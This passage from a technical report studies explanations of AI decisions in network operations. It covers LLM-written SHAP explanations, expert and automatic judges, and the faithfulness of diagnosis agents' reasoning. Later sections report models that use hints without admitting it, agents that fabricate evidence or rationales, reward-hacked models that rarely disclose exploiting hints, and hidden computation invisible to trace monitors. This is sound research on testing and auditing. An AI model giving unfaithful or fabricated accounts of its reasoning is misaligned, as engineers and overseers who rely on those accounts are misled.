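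The tester has to test a change to a concept on the original controller, such as Gelato or Aurora. Changing the concept's value in Agua's surrogate shifts the output by an amount that follows from the surrogate's weights, so the tester learns nothing new about the controller.

*TimeSAE* (2026), which explains time-series models, scores an intervention by its causal concept effect, meaning how changing one concept affects the model's output. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) calculates the probability that changing a concept is enough to change the output. This probability is closer to what an engineer needs when deciding how to get a different result.

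Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, build interventions into training. They attach new concept and output layers to an existing model and train these layers to meet three conditions:

- Changing an absent concept should not affect the output.
- The concepts that are present should be enough to produce the output.
- The effects of separate concepts should add up.

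Rountree and colleagues want to prevent cases where a model labels concepts correctly but its output depends on something else. For example, a bird classifier might report red plumage in every photograph of a cardinal while its prediction depends on the crest. The method has a limitation for network companies. It explains the new layers, which are only another surrogate if the company keeps the original controller in service.

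Like changes to raw inputs, interventions on concepts have to be realistic. Kumar and Ahuja reject tests that delete concepts, because it is unclear what value represents a concept's absence, and the altered state may be unlike any that the model normally produces. Testing the explanation of Gelato's low-quality choice would raise the same difficulty. A test that shortened the recent delivery times from three seconds to one, to see whether Gelato picks a higher quality, would also have to recalculate the buffer to avoid creating an impossible history. Each chunk holds two seconds of video, so a chunk that takes three seconds to arrive drains the buffer by one second, while one that arrives in a second adds to it.

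Recalculating the buffer changes a second concept, so Gelato could then pick a higher quality because the buffer is fuller. The tester can avoid this by simulating the faster network with a lower starting buffer, so that both versions have the same amount of video buffered at the decision. The earlier buffer readings will still differ, so the tester also needs runs that vary the buffer's history while keeping the delivery times as similar as possible. If Gelato still picks low quality on the faster network, "extreme network degradation" was probably not the reason.

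## Expert ratings of explanations written by language models

A tool like Agua takes a lot of preparation because someone has to choose the concepts and train a surrogate. It is quicker to compute SHAP values for a decision and ask a language model to turn them into prose in an engineer's own terms. The network model makes an estimate, SHAP divides the credit among the inputs, and the language model describes the result. The explanation depends on all three steps. Researchers often check the last one by asking experts to rate the text.

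### Forty lightpaths, two raters

The approach had a weak start in optical networks. Ayoub, Natalino and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Interpretability for ML-Based QoT Estimation via Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT the SHAP values for 40 lightpath estimates. Experts then rated the texts on three measures, which the group's later studies kept:

- **Correctness** (yes or no): the text accurately reflects the SHAP explanation.
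- **Scope** (yes or no): the text concentrates on the most important parts of that explanation.
- **Usefulness** (0 to 5): the text helps the rater understand the model's behaviour. This is a rating, not a measured improvement in anyone's decisions.

The experts judged 61.8% of the texts correct. Asking ChatGPT to criticise and improve its own answers raised this only to 65.2%. The revised texts also received the two lowest usefulness ratings, because some were more detailed than the experts wanted.

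Rezaei and colleagues switched to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They used a compressed version with 32.8 billion parameters, small enough to run locally. The model described each of 40 randomly chosen SHAP explanations twice, once with each of two prompts. The baseline prompt listed the SHAP values and asked for a short explanation. The structured prompt added interaction values, which measure how far the joint effect of two inputs differs from the sum of their separate effects. It also explained what positive and negative values mean, and asked for the top two or three inputs and practical advice on reducing errors.

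Two senior researchers with long experience of explanation methods in optical networks rated the texts independently and in random order.

| Measure | Baseline prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| Agreement between raters on correctness | 93% | 95% |
| In scope | 88.8% | 95.0% |
| Agreement between raters on scope | 83% | 90% |
| Average usefulness rating (out of 5) | 3.77 | 4.38 |

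Each prompt received 80 ratings, two for each of 40 texts. The baseline prompt had 77 "correct" ratings and the structured prompt had 78. The gap in scope was wider, with 71 for the baseline prompt and 76 for the structured prompt.

Rezaei and colleagues report a 12.2% improvement in usefulness. The average rating rose by 0.61 points, which is 12.2% of the five-point scale but 16% of the baseline score. The standard deviation was about 1.4 to 1.5 points, more than twice the increase, and Rezaei and colleagues report no test of whether the difference could be due to chance. They could have run a paired comparison, since the explanations from both prompts covered the same 40 lightpaths.

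The structured prompt changed several things at once, so it is unclear from the ratings whether the interaction values helped. The request for practical advice could have raised the usefulness ratings by itself. A third prompt with the same structure but no interaction values would isolate the effect of those values. The raters could probably also guess which prompt had produced each text, despite the random order, because only one prompt supplied interactions to write about.

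The largest difference is between the two studies. Even with a simple prompt, DeepSeek-R1 scored over 30 points higher on correctness than ChatGPT had. The prompts and ratings may not be fully comparable, but the gap is too large to come from a few stray ratings. The language model seems to have mattered much more than the prompt.

The two raters never both rated the same text "incorrect". The structured prompt's texts received two "incorrect" ratings, and the raters disagreed about two texts, so each "incorrect" rating must have come from one rater alone. The same applies to the baseline prompt, which had three "incorrect" ratings and three disagreements. The misread minus sign described earlier came from the baseline prompt. If that text was among the 40, at least one rater did not rate it "incorrect".

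### Errors along the chain

In these studies, an explanation counts as correct if it accurately reports the SHAP values, even if those values misrepresent the lightpath model.

Suppose the attributions are right in a share *a* of cases and the text matches them in a share *b*. Then

a + b − 1 ≤ share of cases where both hold ≤ the smaller of a and b

Rezaei and colleagues did not test the attributions against the model, so we don't know how often they are right. If we assume they are right in 90% of cases, and the text matches them in 97.5%, then the attribution is right and the text matches it in 87.5% to 90% of cases. The share is 87.5% if every mismatched text describes a correct attribution, and 90% if every mismatched text describes an incorrect one.

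A single verdict on a whole text can also miss small errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) checked 100 texts claim by claim. The texts explained predictions about subjects such as exam results and credit risk, and each covered four inputs. A language model extracted the rank, direction and value each text gave for each input, and a simple program compared these with the SHAP table. The texts gave the right direction for 95.8% of the inputs, but 31 of the 100 texts contained at least one error of some kind. He and Martens deliberately started from the worst of four runs, so this is not a typical error rate.

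By this standard, even the example that Rezaei and colleagues published for their structured prompt has a flaw. It lists modulation order first, with a SHAP value of +0.0028, and the number of spans second, with −0.0033, although the number of spans had the larger effect. An expert might reasonably accept this order, but an engineer who reads the list as a ranking would conclude that modulation order mattered more.

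Some of the errors He and Martens found occurred where the SHAP values contradicted common sense. In one case, a lack of family support had raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the language model wrote that it had lowered the chance. Similar errors would be especially harmful in a network, because an engineer most needs an explanation when the model's decision looks odd.

He and Martens also sent the detected errors back to the language model for correction. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, two rounds of revision cut the number of faulty texts from 30 to 3, as measured by the same checker that had guided the revisions. When they added a second critic that asked for smoother prose, 25 to 28 texts were still faulty. This critic sometimes suggested reversing the described effect of an input to fit common sense.

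### The instruction about domain knowledge

The structured prompt in the lightpath study poses a similar risk. If an input seems to reduce bit errors in a way that contradicts domain knowledge, the prompt tells the language model to look for the cause in the interaction values and revise its conclusion.

This can uncover a real effect. Suppose a high number of spans lowers the estimate for one lightpath, although engineers expect more spans to mean more noise. If the path length is fixed, having more spans makes each one shorter, so each amplifier compensates for less loss and adds less noise. The interaction between path length and number of spans could then be the correct explanation.

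The model could also be wrong if the routes with many spans in its training data used newer equipment, which none of the inputs describes. Twelve inputs form 66 pairs, so the language model will probably find some interaction to cite. The engineer then reads a sensible physical reason and misses the sign that the model was wrong.

Rerunning the lightpath model with different numbers of spans at several realistic path lengths can help tell these cases apart. If more spans lower the estimate by the same amount at every length, path length is not the reason, and the reason given in the text is made up.

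Another test keeps the lightpath and its estimate but shuffles the SHAP values among the inputs and rearranges the interaction values to match. Link occupancy might now have the largest positive value, and the number of spans a value near zero. A text that follows the table would then attribute the estimate mainly to occupancy. If it still attributes the estimate to the spans, the language model is relying on domain knowledge about optical networks. Running the test with and without the instruction about domain knowledge would show how much the instruction contributes to this. A text should pass if it reports the shuffled values and adds that they look wrong.

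Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, ran a version of this test on four language models. They reversed the order of importance and flipped every sign in the SHAP table before asking for an explanation. The explanations almost always followed the false ranking, but they restored between 15% and 31% of the signs to their true direction, compared with the roughly 4% that ordinary mistakes would have produced. In the exam data, the models most often restored the sign for past failures, perhaps because it is hard to argue that failing classes helps a student pass.

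Mekrache, Mekki and colleagues, in *On Combining XAI and LLMs for Trustworthy Zero-touch Network and Service Management*, tested a system that predicts when a network application will respond too slowly. A language model then explains the cause and sets new limits for processing power and memory. In 100 trials with random limits and random SHAP values, the language model scored a point if it raised each limit that the SHAP values indicated was a cause. GPT-4 scored 91 and Llama 2 70B scored 89, but some smaller models did far worse. The trials tested whether the model's action follows the SHAP values, but not whether its explanation does.

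### Similarity to an expert's text

To assess the explanations, Mekrache and colleagues compared them with reference texts by ten experts, using four automatic scores. BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L mainly count shared words and word sequences, while BERTScore uses a language model to compare meanings. The results had little to do with the quality of the actions:

| Language model | Correct actions out of 100 | Place among nine models on text similarity | BERTScore |
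|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91 | 6th | 0.69 |
| Llama 2 70B | 89 | 1st | 0.74 |
| Phi-2 | 41 | 2nd | 0.72 |

Mekrache and colleagues conclude from the similarity scores that Llama 2's explanations are trustworthy, but a text can resemble an expert's and still get the main point wrong. For example, "The high span count raises the estimated error rate" and "The high span count lowers the estimated error rate" share eight of their nine words but have opposite meanings.

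The experiment with reversed SHAP tables shows how little such errors can change these scores. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues measured each text's similarity to one a person had written about the same case, on a scale where 1 means identical. Normal texts averaged about 0.92 to 0.93. Reversing the SHAP table lowered the average by at most 0.011, although it made nearly all the rankings and most of the signs wrong. Their claim-by-claim checker did much better in a separate trial, flagging all 60 texts based on scrambled tables and only one of 53 correct texts.

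### HuGLEN and the automatic judge

Expert ratings are slow and expensive, so Rezaei and colleagues published a procedure in July 2026 that uses a few of them to select an automatic judge. They call it HuGLEN, and it has four steps:

1. Four experts independently rated 40 lightpath explanations for correctness, scope and usefulness. DeepSeek-R1 32B had written all 40.
2. Eight language models rated the same texts. Prometheus-7B, a small model designed for evaluation, agreed best with the experts on all three measures and became the judge.
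3. Prometheus-7B rated 100 explanations from each of seven language models.
4. A formula combined these ratings with the size of each model, so that smaller and cheaper models gained points.

Most of the seven models scored close to the maximum on correctness and scope, so they differed most in their usefulness ratings. Gemma 3 12B came first overall.

For correctness and scope, HuGLEN selects the judge by percentage agreement, or how often its verdicts match the experts'. If almost every text is correct, a judge can score well on this measure by labeling every text correct. Simple agreement between a decision tree and a model has the same weakness when attacks are rare.

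Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of matches to expect if both sides gave their usual mix of verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose the experts find 39 of 40 texts correct and one wrong, and two judges rate them:

| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Errors found |
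|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "correct" | 97.5% | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| Flags the wrong text and two correct ones | 95% | 0.48 | 1 of 1 |

Percentage agreement would select the first judge, which is useless for finding errors. Percentage agreement has the same problem with the two human raters in the earlier study. They agreed on 95% of the texts from the structured prompt, but their kappa for correctness was zero or slightly below, because they never marked the same text as wrong. With so few errors, the data can't show whether they would have recognised the same ones, so the low kappa doesn't show that they were careless.

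Reporting kappa is therefore not enough, because a single error would still decide the result. Including more wrong explanations would fix this. A tester could take 40 correct explanations and alter half of them by reversing a sign, swapping the top two inputs or naming an input that hardly mattered. A judge that rated every explanation correct would then agree with the known answers only 50% of the time.

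The altered texts should also come from every language model the judge will rate. Prometheus-7B was chosen as the judge based on explanations from the largest of the seven models, but it then rated explanations from models as small as 1.5 billion parameters, whose mistakes may look different.

The final ranking needs similar caution. HuGLEN's formula is

score = 100 × (0.7 × quality + 0.3 × efficiency)

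Quality is the average of the three ratings, rescaled so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If the best model averaged 0.95 and the worst 0.93, this 0.02 gap would become 70 points in the final score. Efficiency is rescaled similarly, from 0 for the largest model to 1 for the smallest. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the comparison, a 12-billion-parameter model can't score above about 72.5, but Rezaei and colleagues report roughly 78 for Gemma 3 12B. Without the smallest model, the maximum would be about 77, so they may have left that model out of the ranking.

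### Well-rated texts that didn't help

An automatic judge can also use an explanation to do a task instead of rating it. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Quality Without Usefulness* with forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations from SHAP values, using a method whose texts had averaged more than 4 out of 5 for quality in an earlier study. The same two models then acted as readers.

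The readers always saw the forecast and its inputs, and in the main comparisons they also saw the SHAP values. Adding the prose did not significantly improve their accuracy in any of five tasks. For example, they guessed the size of the forecast's error correctly 41.7% of the time without the prose and 39.2% with it. In a second experiment, a text about a different week raised some readers' stated confidence about as much as the right text did.

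The most worrying result came when Lukassen and colleagues made recent consumption implausibly low in cold seasons and implausibly high in warm ones, then reran the forecasting model and SHAP. Readers recognised 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without the prose, but only 15% with it. The prose described the SHAP values faithfully, so it would have counted as correct in the lightpath studies.

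Language models are imperfect substitutes for engineers, and Lukassen and colleagues note that the models are weaker than people at judgements that need numerical checks or deep expertise. Experiments with working operators are needed to find out whether people react the same way. But the altered inputs would be easy to add to HuGLEN. A tester could give the lightpath model an impossible combination of path length and span count, and see whether the prose makes a reader more or less likely to notice.

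### Capture, Characterize, Communicate

Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Trust Gap in AI-Driven Optical Networks with Structured Explainability*, place this work in a framework with three steps:

- **Capture:** the system logs the model's inputs, its output and the state of the network at the time of the decision.
- **Characterize:** a method such as SHAP or a surrogate model measures which inputs drove the decision.
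- **Communicate:** a short explanation card gives the reason, the main factors and something for the engineer to check. The card links back to the log and the measurements.

The ratings in the DeepSeek-R1 and HuGLEN studies evaluate the third step, since they compare the text with the SHAP values. This comparison would not reveal an error in the second step, so that step needs its own fidelity tests.

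The framework's other example has an even longer chain. A learned controller chooses routes in a simulated optical network, a surrogate imitates the controller, and SHAP explains the surrogate. If the surrogate is right in 95% of cases, the attributions in 90% and the text in 97.5%, all three could be right in as few as 82.5%. Available spectrum was the most important input when the controller could choose any route, but one of the least important when the software ruled out impossible choices first. A maintainer could still use such a change to look for faults in the controller's design, if the surrogate reflects the controller.

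Two of the framework paper's claims go beyond what the ratings support. The paper reports that people perceived the prose as more useful than raw SHAP plots, but the baseline in the lightpath study was also prose. It also claims that non-specialist staff can act on a two-sentence explanation without looking at the plots, but the raters were specialists and did not have to act on the explanations.

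Expert ratings are good evidence on the narrower question of whether a language model can turn a SHAP table into accurate, well-focused prose. They showed that ChatGPT often failed at this and that DeepSeek-R1 usually succeeded. Specialists can also notice problems that a comparison with the table would miss, such as impractical advice. The structured prompt's example suggests reducing the number of spans below six "if technically viable". An optical engineer is well placed to point out that, on an existing route, this would usually mean finding a shorter path or rebuilding the line.

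## When a language-model agent explains its own diagnosis

In the lightpath studies, raters could compare each written explanation with a table of SHAP values. When a language-model agent diagnoses a fault, the same model reads the logs, names a cause and writes the reasons, but it produces no such table, so testers need another way to find out which logs and alarms the diagnosis depended on.

### Three texts about one diagnosis

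In an invented example, an engineer opens a ticket that reads "Customers in the north can't reach the billing site. Probably router R7 again." An agent runs 12 queries and concludes that R7 is at fault. Between queries it writes a reasoning trace several pages long. The engineer sees only a summary: "R7 lost a routing session at 03:12, which cut the path to the billing site." An hour later the engineer asks why the agent ruled out the firewall, and it replies that the firewall's error counters were normal.

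Suppose R7 loses a session most nights without harm, and the agent would have blamed the firewall if the ticket had not mentioned R7. Then the engineer's guess determined the diagnosis, and the agent's explanation that R7 lost a session is a fabricated rationale. The engineer will probably take that explanation as independent confirmation of the guess.

The reasoning trace may or may not mention the ticket's influence. A model may even settle on an answer early and keep writing reasons for it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes an experiment that detected this behaviour from models' internal activity.

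An agent's summary can omit information from its trace. *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2026) examined 100 failed diagnoses of faults in cloud software. In 8 of them, the trace included explicit evidence for the true cause, but the final answer omitted that cause. In another 35, the answer ranked the true cause below wrong ones. Summaries can also add information. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, a final prompt told each agent to describe the path the fault had taken, and agents could include links they had never checked with a query.

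When asked about its diagnosis later, the model writes its answer from whatever the conversation still contains, so the answer is a post-hoc explanation. The log of tool calls can expose some false answers. If the agent never queried the firewall, it had no basis for its claim about the counters. If it queried the firewall and the counters were normal, the answer could still be fabricated, because the agent might have blamed R7 whatever the counters showed.

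### A correct root cause without a sound account

Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRCA 2.0*, measured how often agents find the right cause but fail to connect it to the symptoms. They used 500 cases in which testers had deliberately caused a fault in cloud software, so they knew where each fault began and could verify every step from there to the symptoms. Across 11 models, agents named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases, but linked it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. So in about a fifth of the cases where agents named a correct service, they did not correctly explain how the fault had spread.

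A stronger model doesn't necessarily fix this. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, replacing Qwen 3.5 Plus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same agent raised correct diagnoses from 79.2% to 90.0%. Among the correctly diagnosed cases, however, the score for the links between services rose only from 0.66 to 0.67 out of 1. In 54% of the failed runs with Sonnet and 68% of those with Qwen, the agent asserted a link between two services without testing it. On a second set of incidents, even correct runs averaged 0.71 kinds of defect in the investigation, compared with 3.29 for incorrect runs.

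*DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for agents that trace errors through data systems, scores whether the submitted root cause rests on items the agent inspected. An agent that names the right cause without inspecting those items has made a lucky guess. Network testers could run this check first, because it takes little effort and an agent can't have relied on a log it never received. But opening a log doesn't prove that the agent used it.

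These benchmarks compare the agent's account with what happened in the system, so they don't measure faithfulness, which is whether the account matches how the agent reached its diagnosis. An agent that misreads a log, blames the wrong device as a result and reports its reasoning exactly has given a faithful explanation that is wrong about the network. An agent may also take R7 from the ticket and then describe a chain of events that did occur. Every fact in that explanation is correct, but it is unfaithful because the agent didn't use those events to reach its diagnosis.

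### Reasoning failures in cloud diagnosis

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) simplified the diagnosis task so that most errors would come from the model's reasoning. Software had already turned the raw telemetry into alerts, and each case had a single fault. The model could consult a map of the system's components and their dependencies. It had to return three ranked hypotheses, each with a component, a fault type, a path from the fault to an alert and a written justification.

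They tested six open-weight models, from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to Command R+ with 104 billion, on 300 faults in two cloud applications. The models worked in up to three ways: answering in a single pass, alternating between reasoning and tool calls, or writing a plan and then carrying it out. This came to 48,000 runs.

In the smaller application, the best model included the right component and fault type among its three hypotheses in 36% of cases, compared with 6% for random guessing. In the larger one, it did so in only 9% of cases, compared with 0.4% for guessing.

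An agent can give a plausible path for a fault and still get the diagnosis wrong. A path counted as valid if every link in it existed on the map, even if the fault had not travelled that way. When Llama 3.3 worked with tools on the larger application, it gave at least one valid path in 73% of cases but a correct component and fault type in only 1.7%.

To study the reasoning, the researchers read samples of the output and drew up a list of 16 failure types. GPT-5 then looked for these failures in 3,073 records of reasoning, tool calls and answers. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of the labelled records and reported a kappa of 0.92. These are the rates for some of the failures:

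| Failure | Single pass | Reasoning and tool calls | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence too weak for the claim | 85% | 85% | 70% |
| Causal link with no support in the alerts or the map | 84% | 73% | 60% |
| Fabricated evidence, such as an alert that never occurred | 52% | 44% | 45% |
| Anchoring on an early hypothesis | 4% | 24% | 18% |
| Keeping a belief that later evidence contradicted | 0.1% | 5% | 13% |

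The task inflates some of these rates. Every answer needed three hypotheses, and one weak hypothesis was enough to flag the whole case. Riddell and colleagues noticed that models often struggled to come up with a second or third. This may be why weak evidence was associated with slightly more correct answers. Anchoring, repetition, arbitrary choice of evidence and failure to update a belief were better warning signs, each associated with a drop of at least 15 percentage points in correct answers.

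GPT-5 compared the text with the alerts, so its labels show whether the evidence supports the stated reasons, but not whether those reasons led to the answer. If a model invents an alert and reasons from it, a trace that mentions the alert is faithful on that point, even though the alert doesn't exist. The models tested are also weaker than those in current agents, whose failure rates may be quite different.

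The study also withheld one kind of data at a time, which gives direct evidence of what the diagnoses depended on. Accuracy in locating the fault typically fell by 7 to 15 points without metrics, and accuracy on the fault type fell by up to 13 points without logs. Removing the records of calls between services usually helped and raised the share of valid paths by up to 28 points. Riddell and colleagues saw models concentrate on these calls and overlook other relationships, such as which machine a service ran on. A diagnosis can therefore depend heavily on evidence that makes it worse, so a removal test should count changed diagnoses as well as wrong ones.

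### An October 2026 comparison that scores only the answer

Newer agents do much better. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, ran eight agents on 90 incidents from eight public datasets. The most accurate, OpenAI's general coding agent Codex, ranked a correct component first in 87.0% of cases with GPT-6.1 Sol and in 77.2% on average with two cheaper models. An agent that queries the telemetry with SQL, a database language, came second.

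The incidents differ in the kinds of data available. These are the accuracies with the cheaper models:

| Data available | Incidents | Codex | SQL agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics only | 10 | 85.0% | 95.6% |
| Metrics, call records and logs | 49 | 74.8% | 67.8% |
| All of these and system events | 17 | 70.6% | 60.1% |

The agents did best where the most telemetry was missing, but each row contains different incidents, and the 17 with all four kinds of data come from two datasets that may be harder for other reasons. To measure the effect of missing telemetry, Bi and colleagues would have had to run the same incidents with and without the telemetry, as Riddell and colleagues did.

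In one incident, a service called "inventory" became unreachable, and "cart", a service that depended on it, began to fail. Lines in cart's log about refused connections to inventory rose from 43 before the fault to 609 during it. Three agents that saw these lines correctly named inventory. A fourth, Flow-of-Action, follows fixed procedures, and the one it matched to this incident had no step for reading logs. It traced the failure only as far as cart. The agents differ in other ways too, so the missing log may not fully explain the error.

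The scoring gives an answer full marks if the first component on its list is correct, even if the agent invented the evidence. The data for a stricter test already exist. One of the agents receives all its evidence as numbered items in a single prompt and cites the numbers in its answer. In all three of its runs on the inventory incident, it cited the log entry about refused connections, but nobody removed that entry to see whether the answer would change.

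### Hints that models use but do not mention

Researchers have tested reasoning traces more directly on general questions. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint almost certainly influenced the change, so a faithful trace should mention it.

The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. They found that these features changed models' answers but did not appear in the explanations. Models at that time wrote out their reasoning only when prompted to. Developers have since trained reasoning models to write long traces before answering, and *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that such models mention the hints they use significantly more often than other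 models do.

Models that mention hints more often than others can still mention them rarely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises and extends Anthropic's 2025 study, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful reasoning traces were longer than the faithful ones, so a longer trace is not evidence of faithfulness. When training had rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

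Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. It also depended on the kind of hint. Somebody's suggested answer, the kind closest to an engineer's guess in a ticket, had an average rate of 53.9%, the second lowest of the six. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that where and how a cue reaches the model also matters.

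The figures are imprecise because they depend on how the cases were judged. Three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. For suggested answers, agreement between judging methods was as low as a kappa of 0.06, hardly better than chance. The newest models tested date from early 2026, so the results also don't cover the models Bi and colleagues compared.

A different result may matter more to an engineer who reads only the summary. Young searched for keywords that acknowledge a hint and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that the final answers are shorter and leave most things out. In either case, an engineer who read the trace would often have learned about a hint that the summary didn't mention.

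Hints that lead a model to the right answer may be the hardest to detect. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, solving logic puzzles, mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If agents behave similarly in network operations, their explanations would seldom mention a correct guess in a ticket, and operators would have no reason to look for one because the diagnosis was correct.

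A network company can adapt the test by adding an engineer's wrong guess about the faulty device to the tickets of old incidents. Suppose the agent changes its diagnosis to the guessed device in 20 of 100 incidents, and only 6 of those 20 summaries mention the guess. The other 14 present the engineer's mistake as the agent's finding. As with the general questions, some changes could be due to chance, so the tester should also rerun the original tickets to see how often the diagnosis changes without the guess.

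### When the task is too hard without a trace

Hint experiments may make traces look worse than they are. Copying a suggested answer takes no reasoning, so the model can do it without writing anything about it. But if a task has many steps and the model can't reach the answer without writing down intermediate results, the trace has to contain at least some of the reasoning behind the answer. Young credits Baker and colleagues with the related argument that a trace can be highly informative for monitoring even if it isn't a complete account of the model's computation.

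This reply applies to much of what a diagnosis agent does. The Sonnet-based agent in *Beyond Fault Localization* averaged 31 rounds of queries per incident. Each query is visible, and the agent can't know its result before running it. The record is therefore good evidence of where the agent looked and in what order.

How much a model can do without visible reasoning has to be tested, though. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave models meaningless filler text in place of a written calculation. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on multiplying four-digit numbers rose from 71.8% to 81.8%, so the model had used the extra length for calculations that nobody could read. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems rose from 61.7% to 91.7%, although the test method the researchers had to use may have affected which answers they counted. Some models gained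 little or nothing, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse at multiplication.

The last step of a diagnosis is also much easier than the whole diagnosis. Once the agent has gathered evidence about both R7 and the firewall, choosing between them may take no more written reasoning than answering a multiple-choice question. A guess in the ticket could influence that choice even after thirty rounds of genuine investigation. So the trace can be an accurate record of the search and still misstate why the agent chose R7.

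### Removing the evidence an agent cites

In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) propose scoring an agent's record of tool use as a separate output, including whether the evidence in it justifies the proposed action. They also find that evidence of safety becomes much less complete as agents move from reading data to changing configurations. An engineer may approve such a change because of a log entry the agent cites, so it is worth testing whether the agent's diagnosis also depended on that entry.

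The test resembles the perturbation of numeric inputs, but the tester removes a log entry or an alarm. It needs a set of past incidents, and the tester does the following for each one:

1. Run the agent and note its diagnosis and one piece of evidence that it cites.
2. Choose a similar piece that the agent read but did not cite. It should be the same kind of data, from about the same time and from a device about as close to the fault.
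3. Rerun the agent several times with nothing removed, several times without the cited item, and several times without the uncited one.
4. For each version, record the share of runs that name a different cause from the original diagnosis.

Call these shares q₀ with nothing removed, q_c without the cited item and q_u without the uncited item, each averaged over all the incidents. Then

citation effect = q_c − q_u

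Suppose a tester tries this on 100 incidents, with one rerun for each version. The diagnosis changes in 40 incidents when the cited item is missing and in 35 when the uncited item is missing, so the citation effect is only 5 percentage points. Without the second figure, the first would suggest that the citations are often faithful. The citations would do little to help an engineer find the evidence behind a diagnosis, because picking a similar uncited item would work almost as well.

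Even those 5 points might be due to chance. Suppose the diagnosis changes in 20 incidents only without the cited item, in 15 only without the uncited one, and in 20 in both versions. The 95% confidence interval for the difference then runs from about −7 to +17 points. The tester would need about 1,100 incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points with single reruns. That would hardly be worth the effort, since a difference that small would barely help the engineer.

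**Random variation between runs.** Agents can give different answers to the same incident, so some diagnoses will change whatever the tester removes. Bi and colleagues ran Codex and the SQL agent three times each. With GPT-6 Luna, one of the cheaper models, they solved about a third of the incidents in some runs but not in others. With GPT-6.1 Sol, this happened in only 7% to 8% of incidents. This is why the test includes reruns with nothing removed. They can change the meaning of the 40 and the 35 completely:

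| Evidence removed | Changed diagnoses, steady agent | Changed diagnoses, unsteady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 of 100 | 33 of 100 |
| A similar uncited item | 35 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| The cited item | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

The steady agent depends on both items, but its explanation omits evidence that mattered almost as much as what it cited, so the explanation needs to be more complete. The unsteady agent hardly depends on either item, and most of its changes would have happened anyway. It needs a more reliable model before its explanations are worth testing.

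Repeating each version about ten times gives a better estimate for each incident. A diagnosis from a single prompt cost about 5 cents with GPT-6 Luna in the comparison by Bi and colleagues, so 3,000 runs (100 incidents, three versions, ten runs each) would cost about $157.

In the inventory incident, cart's log showed refused connections, and requests to inventory fell from about 1,450 a minute to none. If an agent uses both clues but needs only one, deleting the log entry won't change its diagnosis, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the agent had made up its reason.

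As with overlapping inputs to the lightpath model, the tester has to remove all the items that carry the same information and, in a separate version, an equal number of uncited items. If the diagnosis changes only when the whole group of cited items is gone, the agent was probably using that information, but the test can't show which item supplied it. A low citation effect is weak evidence of fabrication until the tester has tried removing groups. A high effect is easier to interpret, because redundancy tends to hide an agent's dependence on its evidence.

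If the tester removes the log entry, an agent that is free to investigate may run another query and find the drop in requests that way. The tester can prevent this by freezing the rest of the evidence from the original run and asking the model only for a diagnosis. This tests whether the conclusion depended on the cited item, which is what an engineer who asks "why R7?" wants to know. A full rerun tests whether the agent could have reached the same diagnosis without that item.

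How the tester removes an item also matters. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, agents treated silence or missing data as a sign of health in 30% of the failed runs with Sonnet and 44% of those with Qwen. Deleting an alarm may therefore give the agent new, false evidence that the device is fine. To avoid this, the tester should mark both the alarm and the uncited item as unavailable.

An agent may depend on the log entry it cites and still misread it. In the same study, the agent misunderstood what the telemetry meant in 86% of failed runs with Sonnet and 62% with Qwen, for example by confusing the service that made a call with the one that received it. Removing the entry would change such a diagnosis, so the citation would pass a removal test. A tester can look for this error by editing the entry into two versions, one in which inventory refuses cart's connections and one in which cart refuses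 inventory's. If the agent blames the same service both times, it probably did not use the entry the way it says it did.

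## Experiments on whether operators understand and decide better

To find out whether explanations help engineers make better decisions, testers have to give people some cases with an explanation and some without, and compare what they do. Removing a log entry from an agent's evidence can show whether the diagnosis depended on that entry, but not whether the explanation improves the engineer's decision.

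### What to measure

In the case of the model that judges lightpaths, a tester could use these measures:

| Measure | What the engineer does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction on a new case | Says whether the model will accept a lightpath it has not yet judged | Share of correct predictions |
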